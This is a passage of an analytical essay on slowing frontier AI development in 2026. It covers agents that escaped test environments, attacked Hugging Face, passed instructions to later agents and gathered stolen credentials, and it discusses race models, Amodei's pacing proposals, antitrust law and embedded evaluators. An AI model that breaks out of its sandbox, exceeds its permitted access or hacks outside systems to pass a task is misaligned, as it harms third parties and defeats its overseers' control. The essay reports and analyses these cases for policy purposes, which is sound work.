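AISI's numbers are less encouraging. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. That is 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for five other models combined. The nine runs were not independent, because later agents found and followed instructions that an earlier one had left. Still, the models that misbehaved were among the most advanced tested, and the figures show no sign that more capable models behave better.

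Anthropic's incidents support the first step less well than the attack on Hugging Face does, because Anthropic's models had been told to hack something and had false information about where they were. Opus 4.7 is the exception because it continued in all four of its runs after noticing that the target was real, although in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

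Even if the behavior persists, an agent would still need a reason to hijack the whole internet. The security technologist Bruce Schneier calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior" (Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*), after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The description fits the July agents fairly well, since they attacked Hugging Face to pass a test. An agent that had directed much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in the attack once it found no link to its own task. An agent like that would cause a catastrophe only if doing so looked useful for its task.

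That could happen more easily than it sounds, because computers and credentials are useful for almost any task. Of the 100 agents in the investigators' sample, 66 showed a broader interest in acquiring them. Some agents did hold back, though. One vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. Nobody knows whether agents would still hold back if taking over many more systems seemed useful.

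### Whether capability will outgrow the defenses

METR later estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes Amodei's dates easier to believe. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which include much of hacking, since an attempt to get into a system usually either works or doesn't.

A swarm's capability also depends on how many agents it has and how well they work together. Wijk and colleagues think the July group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. A developer that buys more computers can therefore make a potential swarm more dangerous without improving the model. But the July swarm was clumsy. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait, and the group spent days solving a problem that didn't exist.

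It is much harder to say how far these agents are from taking over the internet. They reached dozens of servers at one company, whereas a persistent botnet on the scale Amodei describes would have to get into an enormous variety of machines and stay there while their owners tried to remove it. No one can work out from rates of improvement or the reports on the July attack how much more capability that would take. The estimate of 6 to 12 months is the judgment of someone who sees unreleased models, and outsiders cannot derive it.

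Defenders will have better AI too, and ordinary precautions already worked in several of these incidents. AISI contained its case within about an hour of discovering it, and an automatic scanner removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour online. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system, which checks models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

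However, the safeguards on commercial models can hinder defenders. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI вышел из-под контроля во время теста*, which draws on Reuters, reports that Hugging Face had to analyze the attack with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because leading American models refused to process some of the data. Hugging Face's success in expelling the agents is also weaker evidence than it looks, since most of the 700 agents had already stopped.

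If the danger is an agent escaping from its developer, a handful of companies can do most of the defensive work, and they have the money and the best models. But a botnet that is already loose grows through the worst-protected machines, whose owners may be the last to benefit from better tools.

### Whether the tests resemble ordinary use

All of these agents were working under conditions that customers never encounter. They were told to hack, some of their tasks were impossible, and the testers had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the public ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did. AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity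 outside testing.

A hundredfold reduction is large, but developers run a great many agents. Suppose one run in 1,000 goes wrong under test conditions and one in 100,000 with safeguards. A company that starts ten million runs should then expect

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 bad runs.

These numbers are illustrative, and they probably overstate the problem for everyday work, because an agent asked to make a spreadsheet has little reason to break into anything. They also don't measure how much harm each bad run does. Most would do none, but on 11 July one agent's discovery brought in hundreds of others within hours.

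The comparison with ordinary customers also doesn't quite fit Amodei's argument, because a developer's newest model runs first inside the company, where it has the fewest restrictions. In OpenAI's case, the message boards first appeared during training in May, well before the ExploitGym runs in July. AISI therefore sees a risk from capable agents in internal research settings as well as from people who misuse public models. OpenAI adds that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have similar abilities, and a developer cannot force anyone who downloads an open model to keep its safeguards on.

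### The objection that this was ordinary negligence

The simplest reply to Amodei is that the testers were careless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. A team at the company had noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and OpenAI approved new experiments two days later. OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests.

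The other testers also made mistakes. Anthropic and an outside contractor misunderstood each other about whether the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the harness is the software around the model). AISI gave some agents a faulty prompt that led them to conclude the exercise had no permitted solution, and it never told them to leave real people alone.

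This suggests a remedy that has little to do with the pace of development. Testers can isolate their machines properly, watch the agents as they work, and check that each task has a solution. Similarly, if workers at a chemical plant leave a valve open, people usually conclude that the plant needs better operators, and hardly anyone would ask chemists to slow down.

The objection explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. An open connection does not make an agent attack a company it recognizes as out of bounds. Impossible tasks explain part of the behavior, since 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the July message board came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved. But AISI saw the same kind of behavior in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed to finish the task properly.

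People who worry about the pace also reply that they expect negligence from companies in a hurry. A company that fears losing ground has reasons to restart an experiment before it understands what went wrong. OpenAI's restart two days after opening a security incident is consistent with that explanation, but equally consistent with an ordinary failure of communication. Nothing in OpenAI's account shows that competition caused the decision. People who expect negligence also risk counting every mistake as confirmation. To support the warning about haste, the record would have to show that developers make fewer such mistakes when they have more time.

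AISI made a similar error even though it has no product to sell and no commercial rivals. It explained that open internet access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, and that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This is evidence that commercial rivalry is not the only cause of such errors. It also supports a different version of the warning, that careful institutions fall behind because the models they test change faster than their procedures.

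### Pace and the quality of security

The incidents show that agents had reached a certain level of ability by the summer of 2026 and that the people running them had too little control. They do not show how fast AI is improving, because both findings would hold even if the same models had taken twenty years to build. An argument for slowing down also needs evidence that control improves more slowly than capability.

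That seems doubtful for some kinds of control. OpenAI already had a monitoring system that would have caught the attack, and it now requires such monitoring for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. It did not use the six weeks between the first warning and the attack, so it might not have used six months either.

Investigating the causes of such incidents takes longer. METR has called for independent investigations that would examine, among other things, whether the misbehavior came from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. If the developer trains its next model the same way in the meantime, that model may have the same fault. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack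 a major warning shot that might be the last.

Improving security also slowed OpenAI down. The company suspended some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold while it rebuilt its safeguards, and it reports significant costs and delays to its frontier research. A developer that insists on understanding each serious incident before continuing will develop more slowly, whether or not it intends to.

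## Why companies that fear the race keep racing

A company that slows down to make its models safer gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. The letter that AI company employees signed in July 2026 mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who told a New York Times reporter that some of the people creating AI want an outside force to stop them but feel they can't stop on their own.

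### Two companies and one decision

Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down. The table gives an illustrative value for each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies prefer the outcome where both slow (3 each) to the one where both continue (2 each). But whatever B does, A does better by continuing. It gets 4 rather than 3 if B slows, and 2 rather than 1 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and end up with 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if both companies believe the danger is real, because the values already include their fear of a catastrophe.

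Money is one reason a company might gain the most by continuing while its rival stops. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, a Reuters report, notes that every new capability can help a company justify its next funding round, infrastructure spending or stock market listing. But a company that cared only about safety could have the same payoffs if it thought its rival was more careless.

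The result depends on the companies deciding only once, with nobody to punish a company that continues. If a penalty such as a fine reduced a company's payoff from continuing by more than 1, slowing would be the better choice whatever the other company did.

Repeated dealings can also solve the problem. Suppose the companies face the same decision every month, and each slows for as long as the other does but continues forever once it catches the other cheating. Let d be the weight a company gives to next month compared with this one. A cheater gets 4 a month instead of 3 until its rival finds out, and 2 a month after that. If finding out takes k months, cheating doesn't pay as long as

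d^k ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2

With d = 0.9, the companies can keep slowing if they detect cheating within six months, but not if it takes seven. With d = 0.7, even two months is too long. Verification helps by making k smaller, but outsiders can't easily verify what a company is training. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that a data center training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. This is one reason Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies.

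Cooperation gets harder as a decisive breakthrough approaches. A company that expects someone to win the race within a year has little reason to fear what its rivals will do after that, so d falls just when slowing down matters most.

The dilemma also depends on the payoffs. If a company that continued alone would probably cause a disaster that hurt it too, that outcome might be worth 2.5 to it instead of 4. Each company would then want to slow as long as it expected the other to, and verification might be enough without a penalty. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that includes this case. In its two-player model, the outcome depends on the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Either both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but don't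 trust each other, or the leader pauses while the other player sprints to catch up.

### How much safety a racing team gives up

Real companies can also cut some precautions and keep others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

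A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by cutting its precautions.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. However, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The cost is therefore ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

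s = μ/(e × n), or full safety if this is 1 or more.

More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
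| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when every team knows everyone's capability. The leader then only has to worry about the team in second place, and it sets its safety level at its lead divided by e. It can be careful if its lead is large, but takes hardly any precautions if it is barely ahead.

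Adding teams to the race can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, only the weakest teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

An outside evaluator could confirm that an AI company is keeping its safety promises without telling rivals how good its systems are. The result about knowledge therefore need not count against letting outsiders look into these companies, because the dangerous knowledge in the race model is knowledge of rivals' capabilities.

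The model has serious limits. It assumes that there is a single winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster, but the attack on Hugging Face suggests that a company can do harm long before anyone has won. It also assumes that the teams know exactly how much risk each safety level carries, which insiders and their critics dispute. Armstrong and colleagues mention other complications they left out, such as different levels of enmity between different teams and a race that unfolds over time.

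Safety may not always slow a team down. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that AI companies have a strong incentive to fix their models' behavior themselves, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product and a company that sells one will fall behind. This argument is convincing for harms to customers, but less so when the victim is someone else, as Hugging Face was in July.

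### Anthropic's race to the top

Amodei's answer to the race has been to make safety something that companies compete on, which he calls the "race to the top". Anthropic is supposed to show that responsible practices are possible, and rivals then adopt them because staff, customers and the press come to expect them. He stresses that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In the payoff table, the race to the top is a reward for slowing down. If the reward were worth more than 1, it would solve the dilemma just as a penalty would.

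Recruitment is Amodei's main example. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Public evidence also supports the theory. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stronger safeguards for more capable models. By the following year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released similar policies, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*.

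Amodei admits that the theory contains "a real tension", because a leading company can do more to get others to improve, but being ahead also accelerates the field. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

Zvi uses that concession to argue that if a company can race to the top from second place, it has less reason to fight for first. He thinks Anthropic's example leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, a bad trade in his view because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of the practice's importance. And he sees no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic would notice if it could no longer build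 AI safely, and would then stop.

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training its first Claude model and chose not to release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Amodei told TIME that he suspected he had made the right choice but that it was "not totally clear-cut". The episode supports his view that one careful company can't prevent a race by staying out of it. It also suggests that rivals are unlikely to follow a good example when doing so is expensive. But Anthropic had only about 50 employees then, and a decision by a leading company might have more effect.

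### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In its new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, the company argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. This is the same reasoning as in the payoff table, except that here the company left behind is also the careful one. Anthropic had weakened its policy before. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released a model in one risk class without first fully defining the next class, which it had promised in 2023 to do. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had made that promise obsolete.

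Yet the longest delay of the year began in the same month. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic delayed the model's release, not its training.

In June, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that the rules should come from democratic governments and not from "private companies acting alone", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, and dismisses the offer as a promise the company would never have to keep. However, conditional promises also make cooperation possible when companies deal with each other repeatedly, although they are of little use until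 the companies can check on one another.

The August pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also slowed other development and paused work on its next model, Astra, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The pause was too short to prevent Astra's launch, which began on 3 September.

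Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks after its own models broke into outside systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described the company as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. The reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

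OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause covered training, evaluation and tool use by the company's most capable models. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before restarting. METR and Redwood Research separately found vulnerabilities in an earlier pilot review. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier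 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. In internal tests, the model itself did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits, so repairing the research environments would not have solved the problem.

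### Anthropic's delay from November to January

Unlike the earlier pauses, Anthropic's latest delay was not prompted by an incident. The company will start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Smaller-scale research continues. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

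Press reports differ on whether Anthropic also delayed releases. WPXI's Associated Press report mentions only the training delay, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. According to Lotz, Amodei's essay lists paused launches among the company's voluntary measures. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports more narrowly that Anthropic is holding back some frontier models until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. This account best fits the company's recent behavior, since Anthropic released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

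Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and cannot check when training starts. It also points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of 26 October. The filing is some evidence that the delay is real, since companies face legal penalties for false statements to investors.

Google launched four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan. Google says the last of them ranks first on a well-known index of coding agents. In September one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Meta's position is less clear. Zuckerberg responded to Amodei's September essay without endorsing a slowdown, but ETV Bharat reported that he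 also cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

The payoff table predicts that nobody will slow down alone, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did. One explanation is that continuing after an incident carries risks, such as a second attack or a product that customers can't trust. That would explain the pauses in August and September, but it explains the November delay less well. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, though, a company with a lead has room for some caution. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a six-week delay fits within such a lead. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months when it believed its lead was longer. These few cases are consistent with the model but can't confirm it, because the companies choose which delays to announce and nobody can measure their leads exactly.

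The delays are also small compared with the acceleration. Suppose a new generation of models used to take 12 months and now takes six, in line with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled. A delay of six weeks makes it seven and a half months, which is still 1.6 times as fast as before. (Continued research during the delay would reduce its effect further.)

The record for the race to the top is mixed. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators on the day Amodei announced it, as the theory predicts. Zvi praises both commitments but says that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Pauses and delays seem to spread less easily. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training after incidents of their own, and Google continued its releases after Anthropic disclosed its delay to investors. It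 is too early to tell whether rivals will copy that delay, since Amodei publicized it only on 30 November. If they do not, investor pressure may not be the reason, because Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI. However, Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock at the same time.

### Why the companies can't simply agree to slow down

A binding agreement would solve the dilemma, but American competition law may forbid one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal without asking what effect they had. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

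The legality of a pacing agreement would depend largely on which antitrust test a court used. Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification probably would not save an agreement that a court saw as a plain restriction of output. An agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would look very different. A federal law on cooperative research offers partial protection. Embedded evaluators raise less of a problem because each company can admit them without consulting its competitors.

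Specialists disagree about how serious the obstacle is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had created their own difficulty by what they said. He thinks they should have emphasized joint safety protocols and presented slower releases only as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. Common standards have risks too. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

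On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' public statements, and contains no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety discussions between companies would need a waiver of competition law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as proof that the companies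 knew the risk and went ahead.

The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, and sharing an essay's views is not enough to show that. The training pauses are weak evidence, because each company gave its own reasons and the August pauses came before the essay. Lehane's statement could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed during those weeks.

Even without a verdict, such a lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because the plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. David Sacks, a co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, has called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. But a law requiring every company to slow down would not depend on an agreement between them. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or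 the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

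## What the insiders ask governments to do

Insiders who favor pacing have increasingly asked for a law that would slow every frontier company at once. Such a law would ease both the fear of falling behind and the antitrust problem. Their requests grew more specific during 2026. In July, employees asked the US government to help develop the means of slowing down. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor.

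### The employees' letter

About a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

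The letter soon had 1,224 signers, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Few people from the leading laboratories had signed the 2023 pause letter, but some of their most senior staff signed this one. They include Amodei, Pachocki, Mark Chen (OpenAI's chief research officer), Shengjia Zhao (Meta AI's chief scientist), and Jasjeet Sekhon (Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer).

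The signers asked for the ability to slow AI development later, so someone who thought the current pace was right could sign without contradiction. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described them as urging the government to slow development, which is a broader request than the one they made.

This wording left room for signers with very different views. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of them. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI worries that the governance tools could become excessive. By contrast, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the letter's website that, to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race."

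OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, and Meta declined to comment to CNN. Demis Hassabis had recently called for an international standards body to set protocols for new models, and Altman and Musk endorsed the idea. None of this settled who would decide when to slow down, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that refused.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei began to answer those questions on 12 September. He first proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other frontier companies. Until they do, a company that breaks this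 commitment mainly risks bad publicity.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Governments would have to help, since competition law may forbid some of these agreements. Amodei says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that legislation takes time, so he wants companies to work on voluntary standards in the meantime. Embedded evaluators would again check compliance. Without a law, the only penalty for a company that cheated would be its rivals' response, such as speeding up again.

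The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Governments would have to negotiate and verify these agreements, and Amodei acknowledges that verification will be hard. Meanwhile, he would keep export controls in place. He does not insist on taking the steps in order, so work on an international agreement could begin before the companies have agreed on anything.

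### Five principles for a law

The 30 November essay focuses on what Congress could require domestically. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News lists five principles that would apply to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the company must do | Who checks or decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess a new frontier model when training starts, when internal use starts and before release; disclose serious incidents | Independent auditors |
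| Testing and audit | Submit frontier models to mandatory tests | A government agency or outsiders it licenses |
| Embedded evaluators | Give them access close to an employee's | The evaluators, who verify that safety practices are adequate and work as described |
| Speed limit | Keep a much more capable model out of capability research for 60 to 90 days | A qualified agency, which could extend the wait |
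| Conditions at capability thresholds | Match higher capability with better safety and security | The authorities |

The government's main power would be to stop a model's release, internal use or even training if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public or reached a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Mynavi News and the technology writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, both go through all five principles, and neither mentions a fine for breaking the waiting period.

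Companies would also remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Zvi quotes Amodei as writing that compliance with the new law should not protect them from that liability. Amodei also wants federal rules to set a minimum in most areas, so that states could be stricter.

The fifth principle resembles policies that AI companies have already written for themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because its rivals might not pause too. A law that bound all American companies would remove most of that concern, but not the concern about foreign rivals.

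### The waiting period

Amodei's speed limit is the most novel of the five principles. For 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. According to Freedom Bunker, he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He proposes this limit instead of a ban on all recursive self-improvement, which he points out would forbid even mundane jobs that AI companies have used models for over the years, such as writing code to filter data.

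Suppose that a company takes 120 days to produce a new generation of models, and that work on the next generation cannot begin until the wait is over. With no wait, the loop turns 365/120 = 3.0 times a year. With a wait of 90 days, it turns 365/(120 + 90) = 1.7 times. The effect is greater if AI has already made each generation quicker to build:

| Days to build a generation | Turns a year with no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
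|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

With a 90-day wait, the loop could turn at most about four times a year, even if building a model took no time. The rule therefore works as a speed limit, but it doesn't limit how much capability rises in each turn. A company could partly make up for the wait with bigger jumps.

Total progress would also fall by less than the table suggests, because work on the successor would not stop. People would continue their research during the wait, and so would older models. Let T be the number of days a generation normally takes, w the length of the wait, and f the speed of research during the wait as a fraction of its speed with the newest model. Then

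days per generation = T + w × (1 − f)

If the newest model makes research 25% faster than the previous one did, f is 1/1.25 = 0.8. A 90-day wait then adds only 18 days to each generation. The company produces about 2.6 generations a year instead of 3.0, a reduction of 13%. If the newest model makes research four times as fast, f is 0.25, each generation takes 187.5 days, and the company produces about 1.9 a year. The rule would therefore do little while each model is only a slightly better research assistant than the last, and much more if new models were transforming the research. (The values of f are illustrative.)

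Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a detailed forecasting model to estimate the effect of a wait of 60 to 90 days beginning in January 2027. If the wait covered every improvement, however small, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland calls that coverage assumption generous, and the estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

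The wait is meant both to buy time and to let people study a model before it influences the next one. METR expects a full investigation of misbehavior like the July attack to take weeks or months. That fits reasonably well into 60 to 90 days, but would be much harder to fit into the 14 days that Anthropic is trying out on its own.

Anthropic's trial bars the company from using a model that advances the frontier in research aimed at making future models more capable for the first 14 days after the model's training ends. Researchers may still use the model for safety and security work once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Parekh notes that Amodei describes this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

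Häggström considers 14 days almost worthless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days if no progress happened during them, an assumption that favors Amodei. If progress continued at 80% of its normal pace (f = 0.8), the gain would be only about 17 days. Lifland is less dismissive. He estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it throughout, would delay the start of rapid self-improvement by about two weeks and the loss of control by about four. He calculates that the six-week pretraining delay would gain only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

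Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do the same. Amodei would probably answer that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so 90 days could use up a whole lead. But with f at 0.8, a 90-day wait sets progress back by only 18 days per generation, less than the six weeks Anthropic has already given up on pretraining. If the wait would set Anthropic back much more than that, the newest model must be contributing a great deal to its successor, which is when Amodei thinks a wait is most needed.

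### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has begun the first of Amodei's three steps. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the information and report their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

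Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. These terms took some negotiation. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

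Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only organization in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

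METR's November report on the acceleration of Anthropic's research was separate from the embedded arrangement. The work began well before that arrangement, McCandlish said in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. The report still gives an idea of what outside access can achieve. Anthropic redacted much of it, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also disagreed publicly with part of Anthropic's August risk report. An outside team can evidently criticize its host, but readers cannot verify all of the criticism.

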